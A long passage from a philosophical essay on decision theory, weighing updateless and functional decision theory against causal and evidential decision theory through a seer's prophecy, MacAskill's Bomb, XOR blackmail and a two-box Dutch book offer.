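Each side can support its choice of comparison with a respectable rule. Refusers can say that people should use all their evidence. The shopkeeper knows that he has heard the prophecy, so he should compare himself with others who have heard it, just as a patient with a test result should ask how people with that result have fared. Payers can cite the rule that a study of a treatment's effect should not restrict its sample by something the treatment affects. If a vaccine keeps most people out of hospital, a study of hospital patients alone will miss most of its benefit. A shopkeeper's policy affects whether he hears the prophecy, so a comparison restricted to people who hear it likewise misses the benefit of being a payer.

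But to apply either rule, we must already know whether we are evaluating the policy or the act of burning 10. If we are evaluating the policy, hearing the prophecy is one of its results, so we should let it vary. If we are evaluating the act, the prophecy came first, so we should hold it fixed. UDT and CDT disagree about which to evaluate, so neither average is neutral evidence for or against premise 4.

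One of Schwarz's readers tried to settle the matter by supposing that the predictor never errs. The group in which refusers are said to do better would then contain no payers. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, and the 99% seer is fallible.

Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" leads to deadlock, and argues that a newer version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not resolve it. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher agrees that arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer CDT or its disposition-based rival. Fisher suggests getting around the deadlock by asking which theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality, and argues that the disposition-based theory does. If one of those purposes is to identify ways of deciding that leave people better off, the gap between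 99 and 1.1 is relevant evidence. If the only purpose is to judge what someone did with the options he had, the refuser who kept his 10 did nothing wrong.

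## Paying when the loss is certain

If we judge the hearer only by how he chooses among his options, we can argue against paying without averaging over outcomes. He knows before he decides that he is certain to lose 100 if he doesn't pay and 110 if he does.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls the principle behind this objection Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of both the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Such an agent doesn't need expected utility theory to decide. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect the principle.

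Under a related rule, "Don't Make Things Worse," it is irrational to do something that will definitely leave matters worse. On a causal reading of this rule, it is also irrational to take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, since leaving the $1,000 behind makes the agent $1,000 poorer whatever box B holds. Guaranteed Payoffs is a weaker rule that doesn't apply to the ordinary problem, where the agent can't see whether box B is full, and both EDT and CDT agents obey it. A critic of UDT can therefore appeal to it without assuming that CDT is right.

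Some Bayesians would object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to its evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would support the same argument. The shopkeeper doesn't even need to be nearly certain that the run happened, because burning 10 leaves him 10 poorer whether it happened or he dreamt it.

MacAskill also argues that judging choices by the prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus, so she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that UDT agrees, because a policy can prescribe a different sandwich for each thing she might learn, and the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. UDT conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs only when what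 an agent would do after one observation affects how it fares when it doesn't make that observation. For example, the shopkeeper's willingness to burn 10 after a prophecy benefits him on the days when the seer stays silent.

### A bomb and a leg

MacAskill's own example, Bomb, involves a greater loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict its choice, and she would put a bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that she predicted "right" and planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

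FDT recommends the left-hand box, which MacAskill considers much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. The arithmetic is the same as in the prophecy case. Let $D$ be the disutility of burning to death, measured in dollars. A policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected loss of $10^{-24}D$, compared with 100 for the right-hand box, so taking the left-hand box is the better policy whenever $D$ is below $10^{26}$. If the seer were as accurate as this predictor, a policy of paying her anything up to about $10^{26}$ would also be better than losing 100. At her actual accuracy of 99%, the limit is 9,800, and someone who pays just under that after hearing the prophecy loses almost 9,900 when he could have lost 100.

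Most people accept trades like this in advance. Someone who drives across town to save $100 runs a risk of dying far greater than one in a trillion trillion. But the driver accepts that risk before knowing the result, while the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing the bomb.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which the sacrifice is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes only those she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Her predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for the sleeper. FDT implies that someone who has been awake for thirty years should now cut off the leg. Defenders of FDT have objected that "for no benefit" is unfair, because being disposed to cut off the leg is what gets people woken. He replies that a person who is already awake knows that cutting off the leg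 will achieve nothing.

If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, and waking is worth $W$ and the leg $L$, the policy of cutting is better when

$$0.999\,(W - L) > 0.001\,W$$

That is true for any leg worth less than about 99.9% of everything the sleeper gains by waking.

| | Chance that someone with the policy must make the sacrifice | The sacrifice | What the policy achieves |
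|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy, payment of 10 | 1% | 10 | Cuts the chance of losing 100 from 99% to 1% |
| Prophecy, payment just under 9,800 | 1% | Almost 9,800 | The same |
| Bomb | 1 in a trillion trillion | A life | Saves a $100 fee |
| Leg | 99.9% | A leg | Raises the chance of waking from 0.1% to 99.9% |

Unlike an unlucky payer, someone who cuts off his leg can't blame bad luck for the loss. But he has had thirty years of life that he would almost certainly have missed under the other policy. In this respect he resembles Drescher's agent, who gives up $1,000 while looking at a full box.

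Bomb is also less robust than the prophecy case. One reader of MacAskill's essay points out that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have met her one error in a trillion trillion. A sensible prior would allow for that, perhaps with a one-in-a-million chance that she is a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. Taking the left-hand box is then the better policy only if burning to death is less bad than losing $100 million, and many people would conclude that they should pay the $100. Similarly, a very small chance of meeting a perverse seer makes it a mistake to pay the seer almost 9,800, while paying 10 remains right under much larger doubts. But these doubts help updateless decision theory only with the horrifying examples, because Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying 10 for nothing.

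*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. It argues that one-boxing must then be right in Newcomb's problem, and it applies the same approach to Bomb. MacAskill could grant the dependence for the sake of argument and still keep his principle. The dependence explains why people who would take the left-hand box so rarely find a bomb in it, but it doesn't help someone who has already found one.

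### Making the bad outcome impossible

Nate Soares, who wrote the FDT paper with Yudkowsky, argues that a firm policy prevents the bad outcome from arising at all. He makes the argument in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. A deterministic program considers several acts but will perform only one, so a complete description of the program performing any other act contains a contradiction. Every decision therefore involves reasoning about impossible situations. Soares holds that people write decision algorithms precisely so that it would be contradictory for the algorithm to choose badly.

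He illustrates this with an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, and it would then also need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent supposedly knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would lose it $900 overall, so it takes the $1, and the description of its situation is true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. The description is then false, so nobody can put them in that situation.

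Soares applies the idea to XOR blackmail with a perfect predictor. If the homeowner would refuse to pay, the letter comes only when she has termites, and if she would pay, it comes only when she has none. Her policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, and Soares thinks controlling the letter isn't worth $1,000.

With an infallible seer, the shopkeeper could make the same argument. If he would pay, then it is impossible for him to hear the prophecy. The seer doesn't know this when she starts to think about him, so she has to imagine telling him, and his imagined response determines whether she speaks. Soares says of such cases that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

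However, the seer in the prophecy case errs once in a hundred times, so a payer can hear the prophecy. Soares allows for error, describing the aim as making bad futures impossible or at least very unlikely. He notes that XOR blackmail works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably 51% if the termites cost enough. But hearing the prophecy is unlikely for a payer only under the prior, before she has heard it. Once the seer can err, the argument about contradictions reduces to the expected-value calculation. The argument explains why payers seldom hear the prophecy, but it gives those who do no additional reason to burn their 10.

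Soares's correspondent raises a similar objection. FDT may be the best algorithm to have beforehand, but someone who cares about his own life from now on should do what is best given what he has learned. Soares replies that he has committed himself to following FDT and can act on that commitment, which he compares to keeping a New Year's resolution. The comparison doesn't quite fit the prophecy case. A dieter who gives in today can expect his future selves, who reason as he does, to give in too. Being able to keep a resolution shows that the shopkeeper can burn the 10, but it doesn't show that he should. Unlike the dieter, he has no future selves to cooperate with, because he will never face a seer again.

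### The price of a good policy

Demski accepts that the agent in Bomb has been unlucky but denies that this counts against its policy. He compares the critic to a gambler who had odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then complained that the bet was unwise. This is a good defence of having adopted the policy but a weaker defence of carrying it out, because a gambler has usually handed over his stake before the dice are rolled, whereas the shopkeeper still has his 10.

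A bet that the loser can refuse to settle is a closer comparison. Suppose a good predictor offers an agent a fair coin toss, in which it wins $2 or loses $1. Nobody enforces the bet, but the predictor pays a winner only if she predicts that it would have paid her after losing. An agent who would settle expects to make

$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

dollars, and one who would back out expects to make nothing. Yet once the agent has lost, it knows that handing over the dollar will only make it a dollar poorer, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that it should back out. Many people would say that the loser ought to pay. This is some evidence against the principle, although part of the intuition probably comes from respect for agreements, and the shopkeeper has agreed to nothing.

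Armstrong, whose pragmatic version of FDT requires a usable correspondence between agent and predictor, treats Bomb as a two-player game and compares it to an attack with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can pay $100 to recover it or refuse and suffer a much larger loss. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted effort and drawn police attention, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that would refuse is therefore safe unless he misjudges it. If he does, it loses its data, which Armstrong regards as the downside of a policy that protects it the rest of the time. He thinks critics are judging the branch where the prediction has failed, while defenders are judging the policy as a whole, and he doubts that the word "rational" settles which of them is right.

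People sometimes accept a certain loss in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Responders reject lopsided offers even though a small share is better than none, and proposers learn to offer more.

However, responders and companies usually have other reasons to refuse. A responder who rejects an offer punishes greed, and a company that refuses to pay may deter next year's extortionists. The prophecy case excludes all such reasons. When philosophers exclude them from blackmail cases too, they no longer agree that the victim should refuse. Schwarz thinks the victim should give in if it costs only $1. Armstrong objects that when the stakes are so unequal, people are tempted to take the safe option out of fear, which makes their intuitions less informative. His objection is reasonable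 for Bomb, but people still disagree about the prophecy case, where the stakes are small.

Demski describes the same disagreement in game-theoretic terms. FDT recommends the strategy that is best for the whole game, while CDT requires the agent's choice to be best from each point onwards. Guaranteed Payoffs applies CDT's requirement to the last move, when the agent has nothing left to learn. Like a CDT agent on Monday, anyone who follows "Don't Make Things Worse" has a reason, before the seer makes her prediction, to wish that he would break the rule. A supporter of the rule has to say that this is a smaller fault in a theory than recommending a pointless loss.

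### Whether the hearer is real

Some defenders of FDT instead deny that the hearer knows he has lost the 100. If the seer predicts by simulating people, she simulates the shopkeeper's response to the prophecy before she decides whether to speak. So a person who hears the prophecy, they argue, can't tell whether he is the shopkeeper or the simulation. If he is the simulation, paying will keep the seer quiet and save the real shopkeeper's 100.

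Suppose the simulation always answers as the shopkeeper would, and the seer misreads its answer 1% of the time. Let $s$ be the hearer's probability that he is the simulation. By paying, he saves the real shopkeeper at least 98 on average if he is the simulation, and wastes 10 if he isn't. He should therefore pay if

$$98s > 10\,(1 - s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s > \frac{10}{108} \approx 0.093$$

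The seer simulates each shopkeeper once and speaks to him at most once. If the hearer thinks he is equally likely to be having any of these experiences, $s$ is at least one half, and he should pay.

This reasoning is entirely causal, because the simulation's answer causes the seer's silence. If it works, a CDT agent who cares about the real shopkeeper should pay too. Premise 2 of the average-outcome argument would then be false, and CDT agents would lose no more than anyone else. The reply may defend paying against Guaranteed Payoffs, but it gives no reason to prefer UDT to CDT.

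It also depends on what the simulated agent sees. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai notes that the original description of Bomb doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If the simulated agent doesn't, an agent who sees a bomb knows that they are real and that the predictor has erred, so UDT also recommends paying the $100. Bomb*, the version in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, removes the ambiguity because its predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The prophecy case is also unambiguous, since the seer considers how the shopkeeper would respond to the prophecy itself.

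Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the reply. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and he knows he is conscious, so he knows he isn't the simulation. Second, decision theorists generally assume that agents are self-interested, so if he were the simulation, he would care about what happened to the simulation, not to someone in the outside world.

A LessWrong commenter replies to the first objection that if the shopkeeper can tell himself apart from the simulation and acts on the difference, the simulation predicts him poorly. That seems right for any difference that affects his choice. Suppose he reasons, "I am conscious, so I am real, so I should keep my 10." An accurate simulation would produce the same words and also keep its 10, whether or not it felt anything, and the seer would speak. Even if this reasoning is sound, only people who refuse to pay reason this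 way. But the reply doesn't show that the shopkeeper is really in doubt about whether he is the simulation, and it doesn't apply if the seer predicts people from gossip without simulating anyone.

The objection from self-interest is harder to answer. Dai calls an agent indexically selfish if it cares about whichever person it happens to be. Such an agent would reason that if it is the simulation, it will cease to exist once it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, choosing the bomb will kill it, so it should pay the $100. UDT can't represent these values because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in a history is "me". Dai thinks this is a real problem if UDT is meant for humans, who plausibly have such values.

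One reader replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind itself to the left-hand box before opening its eyes. Dai agreed, but said that an agent who hadn't done so could still defend paying the $100, and he didn't know how to answer it. The commenter who defended the simulation reply against Bentham's Bulldog instead rejects indexical selfishness. He says that if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside to be happy too. Another reader in that discussion gives an example of how copying makes selfishness unstable. After someone is copied, one copy can have one scoop of ice cream or let the other have two. Before the copying, a selfish person wants the chooser to give the ice cream away, but afterwards the chooser keeps it. The same change of preference leads people to refuse to pay after hearing the prophecy, so someone who accepts the change in that case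 is unlikely to abandon selfishness because of the ice cream example.

### A seer who never errs

If the seer is infallible, a payer loses nothing and a refuser loses 100. No payer ever actually burns 10, so nobody turns a loss of 100 into a loss of 110. Guaranteed Payoffs can still be used to object to what a payer would do, but no payer ever makes a payment that violates it.

It is also unclear what it would mean to advise someone who has heard an infallible seer, because everyone in that position is a refuser and nobody advised to pay will do so. If she cannot be wrong, refusing is the hearer's only option. If she could be wrong but never has been, he can pay, but doing so would prove her wrong, and he would be an unlucky payer like those in the original case. We can still compare the two policies, and paying is better.

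Advice isn't wrong just because the hearer won't take it. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* shows this with a different case, in which an oracle tells you that you will take a guaranteed $1 instead of a guaranteed $100. Gallow thinks you should still take the $100. If you take the $1, you may have known you would, but it wasn't inevitable. Had you taken the $100, the oracle would have said something else or been wrong, and you would not have had that knowledge. Similarly, the words "you will not then pay" give the shopkeeper no reason to refuse. But defying Gallow's oracle makes you $99 richer, while defying the seer makes the shopkeeper 10 poorer.

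### Why a known prophecy misleads people

Gallow uses such cases to argue that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. Foreknowledge here means knowledge that comes from the future events themselves, as if the oracle had seen them. The seer only predicts, but Gallow thinks causal decision theorists should treat reliable prediction and reliable foresight alike, because both can give people an illusion of control.

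In one example, it is Christmas Eve and there are two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells you that whichever present you put it on contains the toy. Santa has already packed the presents, so although you may be tempted to put the sticker on your own, your choice affects only what you should believe is inside. Gallow suggests imagining a friend who can see into the boxes. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her own present, the friend would see that she was wasting the money, whichever present held the toy.

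We can apply the same test to the shopkeeper. Paying would be evidence that seers rarely speak to people like him, and he may feel that it somehow puts him among the people who escape the loss. But a friend who knows that the seer has spoken sees only that the shopkeeper burns 10 for nothing.

Gallow also describes the opposite mistake, a fatalistic illusion. A pauper is being sent into battle. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life's savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. He then knows only that he will survive, not that he would survive whatever he did, so he would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't need the armour. If he buys it, it very probably saves his life.

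The shopkeeper would make the pauper's mistake if he refused because the seer had told him he would, since he can still choose whether to keep the 10. But it is no mistake to treat the 100 as lost whatever he does, because the run, unlike the pauper's battle, came before the choice. CDT's advice to the pauper also depends on how likely he thinks he is to buy armour. If he values his life at ten times his savings, CDT recommends armour only when he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it. Gallow considers this dependence a genuine problem for CDT, though not one that foreknowledge creates. The problem doesn't arise for the shopkeeper, because refusing is better by 10 however likely he thinks he is to pay.

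Gallow's account explains why someone might wrongly feel that paying will help. It doesn't show that a UDT agent makes this mistake, because the agent agrees that the 100 is gone and that burning the 10 won't bring it back. The agent could also ask what a friend would have wanted on Monday, before the seer made her prediction, and that friend would have wanted him to be a payer. Gallow's test favours the friend who knows more. A defender of UDT has to deny that knowing more always puts someone in a better position to judge what to do, and that is a substantial thing to deny when the better-informed friend can see exactly what the payment will achieve.

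## Whether the argument counts against causal decision theory in particular

Suppose the average-outcome argument survives all these objections, so that refusing is irrational and agents should abandon CDT. A shopkeeper who switched to EDT would still refuse after hearing the prophecy. The seer could foresee this too, so the shopkeeper would still lose 99 on average. Premise 2 is therefore as true of EDT as of CDT, and anyone who accepts the other premises should conclude that EDT is also irrational.

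### What a theory evaluates and what it counts

CDT and EDT count different kinds of dependence between a choice and its outcome, but both evaluate acts by the posterior. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats the kind of dependence and the use of the posterior as separate features of a theory. It combines the options for each in every possible way, which gives six theories.

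| | Counts evidence | Counts causal effects | Counts logical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates acts by the posterior | EDT | CDT | Updateful FDT |
| Evaluates policies by the prior | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |

UDT belongs in the bottom row, but its column is disputed. An agent that maximises $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi]$ follows updateless EDT. The paper groups UDT with FDT instead, because Dai's theory seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem.

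In the prophecy case, every theory in the top row recommends refusing to pay, and every theory in the bottom row recommends paying, although updateless CDT does so only if the shopkeeper's policy came before the seer's prediction.

The shopkeeper's policy influences both the seer's prediction and what he does with the 10. The prediction determines whether she speaks, and her speaking causes the run. A CDT agent treats his act as if it were set by an outside intervention, so the act carries no information about his policy or the prediction. For an EDT agent, the act is evidence about his policy, and would normally be evidence about the prediction too. But he already knows that the seer has spoken, so he learns nothing more about the run from his own act. Updateful FDT doesn't help either, because it also takes the prophecy as given. An updateless agent chooses the policy and lets everything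 that follows from it vary, including the prophecy.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for a different reason, which is that its followers imagine breaking too many correlations. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent imagines that the predictor errs exactly when the agent takes one box. That may be a mistake, but it can't be what is wrong with refusing to pay the seer, because an EDT agent refuses too, without making it.

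EDT does have one advantage here. On Tuesday, an EDT agent would give up to 97.9 for the banker's order, while a CDT agent declines it even if it is free. The EDT agent loses his reason to sign only when he hears the prophecy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) notes that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent likewise wants to commit to one box until it sees what the boxes hold. An EDT shopkeeper with a banker therefore has an extra day to save himself, but one who first hears of the seer on Wednesday is no better off than a CDT agent.

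### Paying for causal reasons

An agent that reasons only about causes can still pay. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* develops a version of updateless CDT called policy-based causal decision theory. The agent supposes that something outside the system sets its policy, works out the causal effects of each policy, and performs the act prescribed by the policy with the highest $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{policy})]$. If the shopkeeper's policy is a cause of the seer's prediction, setting that policy to "pay" reduces his expected loss from 99 to 1.1.

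An experimenter could measure the quantities in this calculation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that one could assign decision rules to people at random and record how they fare, much like the trial in which a coin makes shopkeepers payers or refusers before the seer studies anyone. FDT requires us to evaluate the effects of changing what a function returns, and nobody has described an experiment that would measure those effects.

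Barnett has to say what a policy physically is and when it begins to exist. In a deterministic universe, the initial state already settles what the shopkeeper will do, and it would be odd to say that he controls that state. Barnett defines the policy as the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a person, this is some collection of neurons, and for a computer program, it is the original source code.

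This answer makes policy-based CDT's recommendation depend on when the seer made her prediction. If she studied the shopkeeper last week, his neurons could influence her prediction, so the theory recommends paying. It recommends refusing if she made the prediction before he was born, because his neurons didn't exist yet. UDT recommends paying in both cases.

What Barnett's theory recommends can also depend on how an agent was designed. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against another that uses the same decision algorithm. If two students built the agents by copying the algorithm from a whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, and the theory recommends cooperating. If the students chose the algorithm independently, neither agent's policy causes the other's, and the theory recommends defecting. An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases.

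A causal decision theorist will object that the shopkeeper can't affect on Wednesday what his neurons were like on Monday. Barnett replies that anyone free to choose an act is also free to choose a policy, since a policy is only a list that pairs decision problems with acts. But this reply uses "policy" in a different sense. The shopkeeper may be free to decide what goes on the list, but the seer examined his neurons, and the shopkeeper can no longer affect what they were like then. Policy-based CDT recommends paying because it treats his present choice as an intervention on an earlier cause. A causalist can accept every arrow in Barnett's diagram and still deny that the shopkeeper can now intervene on that cause.

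The theory also has to ignore the prophecy when it evaluates policies. Barnett discusses this problem using counterfactual mugging and argues that the agent should pay, because it should disregard everything it learned after its policy came into existence, including how the coin landed. But Barnett concedes that ignoring evidence about the world one is actually in looks irrational.

Causal theorists have a reason to let the prophecy vary with the shopkeeper's policy. When they imagine changing something, they let its effects change too, and the prophecy is an effect of the policy. The coin toss in counterfactual mugging is not an effect of anyone's policy, so the same reasoning would leave it fixed. An agent could therefore pay the seer but refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being inconsistent.

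Policy-based CDT also doesn't require people to act as though they had always behaved ideally. In one of Barnett's examples, a gym membership costs $600, with a $100 discount for anyone who registered last year, and is worth $550 to a man who can't remember whether he registered. The best overall plan was to register and then join. If he thinks the probability that he registered is $p$, joining is worth $100p - 50$ dollars on average, so under both CDT and policy-based CDT he should join only if $p$ is above one half. The policy covers only the decision he now faces, and he treats whether he registered as an uncertain fact. Meacham's alcoholic could use the same approach to stay away from the bar, even though his best strategy was to go and not drink.

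### Changing the agent's beliefs about who it is

Policy-based CDT changes what the agent evaluates, whereas Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, change only the agent's beliefs about where in the world it is. They start from the idea that someone in the shopkeeper's position may be a simulation, and so has a causal reason to pay. They ask how far this reasoning extends, including whether it covers predictors that often err or don't simulate anyone.

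The paper handles errors by supposing that the predictor sometimes guesses. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves like one who tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads. The agent then needs a rule for dividing its confidence among the situations it might be in. The paper's main rule is generalised thirding, under which the probability of being in a situation is proportional to the number of times the agent should expect to be in it.

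We can apply this rule to the seer if we assume that a simulated shopkeeper cares about the real one. A seer who is right 99% of the time is equivalent to one who simulates the shopkeeper and goes by his answer in 98% of cases, and tosses a coin in the other 2%. On average, a shopkeeper who always pays is simulated 0.98 times and hears the real prophecy 0.01 times. When he hears the prophecy, he should therefore think there is a 98/99 chance that he is simulated. Paying saves the real shopkeeper 110 if he is simulated and wastes 10 if he isn't, so he has good reason to keep paying. A shopkeeper who always refuses is also simulated 0.98 times on average but hears the real prophecy 0.99 times, so he has about an even chance of being simulated. Paying would save 100 if he is simulated and waste 10 if he isn't, so he has reason to change his policy. Paying is therefore the only policy that a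 CDT agent has no reason to abandon.

Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the policy that is best in advance is always among those that CDT allows, given suitable beliefs about where one is. Most of their results require the behaviour of the predictor, and of anything else that depends on the agent, to change smoothly with the agent's policy. They also prove that if this behaviour can change suddenly, there is a problem in which CDT never allows the best policy. That proof assumes that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise.

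The theorem also doesn't rule out CDT allowing policies other than the best one. In the main example, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who has to cooperate twice, and whose chance of cooperating rises with her own. CDT allows her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy as judged in advance. But it also allows a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available, as well as never cooperating. The prophecy case doesn't have this problem because it has only one stable policy.

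The approach is harder to believe when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, because it always matches what the agent does. If so, a shopkeeper facing a seer who bases her predictions on gossip would have to take seriously the possibility that he is one of those predictions.

### XOR blackmail

One might suspect that UDT recommends paying in the prophecy case simply because payers are better off. XOR blackmail tests this. In that case, the predictor is infallible, and the homeowner gets the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay. Soares and Fallenstein called an earlier version Evidential Blackmail.

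Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and imagine 100,000 homeowners who would pay on getting the letter and 100,000 who would not.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number with termites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who get the letter | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Average loss among those who get it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss over all 100,000 | $10,990 | $10,000 |

A survey of only the letter's recipients would make paying look better than it is, because payers get the letter when their houses are sound and refusers get it when their houses are infested. A policy of paying doesn't prevent termites, and it costs $990 on average.

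EDT agents nevertheless pay, while CDT agents refuse. UDT agents also refuse, because refusing is the better policy. In Barnett's diagram of the case, the policy influences the prediction but not the termites, so policy-based CDT also recommends refusing.

Among people who hear the prophecy, refusers do better on average, but payers do better overall. The pattern is reversed in XOR blackmail, where payers do better among people who get the letter but refusers do better overall. In both cases, EDT recommends the act that does better among recipients, and UDT recommends the act that does better overall. CDT recommends refusing in both cases, so it agrees with EDT about the prophecy and with UDT about the letter. Applied to XOR blackmail, the average-outcome argument would therefore count against EDT and in favour of CDT.

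### An offer that only CDT accepts

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a decision that does count against CDT in particular. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer can't make himself less predictable by choosing at random.

The box he buys contains money only if she predicted him wrongly, so on average buying gains him

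$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25$$

dollars. Declining costs nothing, and EDT recommends it. A CDT agent, however, treats the contents of the boxes as independent of what he now does. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and let $p_0$ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability $p_0 + p_2$, and the second with probability $p_0 + p_1$. Together these come to

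$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \geq 1$$

so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing $3. That box is worth at least $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.50$ dollars to him, and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he takes his own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives verdicts for the ordinary Newcomb problem and for a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. The table combines these with the cases above.

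| | Prophecy case | XOR blackmail | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a twin | Two-box offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Refuse | Pay | One box | Cooperate | Decline |
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Both boxes | Defect | Buy |
| Updateful FDT | Refuse | Refuse | One box | Cooperate | Decline |
| Updateless EDT | Pay | Refuse | One box | Cooperate | Decline |
| Updateless CDT | Pay | Refuse | One box | Defect | Decline |
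| FDT | Pay | Refuse | One box | Cooperate | Decline |

(Updateless CDT gives the verdicts shown for the prophecy case, Newcomb's problem and the two-box offer only if the policy existed before the prediction.)

The buyer learns nothing about the boxes before he chooses, so his loss can't be blamed on updating on an observation. The offer also weakens the defense that CDT agents do worse because they had worse opportunities. A refuser who hears the prophecy has only losing options and takes the smaller loss, whereas the buyer could have declined the offer and lost nothing, whatever the boxes contained. He gives money to someone who has a motive to make him the offer and can keep making it to other CDT agents.

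Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent knows that he will buy a box tomorrow, and today he expects, as an observer would, that the purchase will lose him $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both this offer and the boxes. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

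CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor examines them between the two decisions, and they lose their influence over her prediction. The shopkeeper who would sign on Monday and refuse on Wednesday can give the same explanation. But in the offer, the seller has already made her prediction by the first day, and the buyer gets no new evidence about the boxes between the two days.

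### How causal decision theorists reply

Schwarz rejects the assumption that CDT recommends buying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he argues that an option must maximise expected utility by the agent's probabilities at the time of choice, not by those the agent had before deliberating. As the buyer settles on the first box, he becomes confident that the seller foresaw this and put the money in the second. If he turns to the second, the money is probably in the first. If he decides to buy neither, both boxes probably contain money. None of the three choices is stable, so Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent.

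Neal gives a reason to think that she often couldn't. In a different problem, Newcomb insurance, people choose boxes and then bet on whether the predictor was right about them. Many people who reason causally about it will keep reversing their decision. Neal imagines them pressing a button to switch between one box and two until a timer stops at a moment they can't predict. Their final choice could depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. He concludes that predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require simulating all of a person's thoughts in detail. The two-box offer produces the same kind of vacillation, so his argument plausibly applies to human buyers who follow CDT as carefully as Schwarz recommends.

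But the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she predicts the buyer's choice of box correctly 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the other box instead of $3. A CDT agent who judges by his initial probabilities expects to gain at least a cent, but on average he loses about a cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are predictable even when this hurts them, as in rock-paper-scissors. One online program that plays the game had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program whose code the seller has read is fully predictable to her.

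Giving the buyer a coin doesn't fully solve the problem. As a CDT agent, he never strictly prefers tossing it to buying the box he thinks best. And if the seller can see him toss it, she can empty both boxes when he does. Tossing then causes a loss, so he goes back to choosing a box himself. Cooper and colleagues' approach doesn't help either, because they allow the agent to randomise and say their version of CDT works badly when the agent can't.

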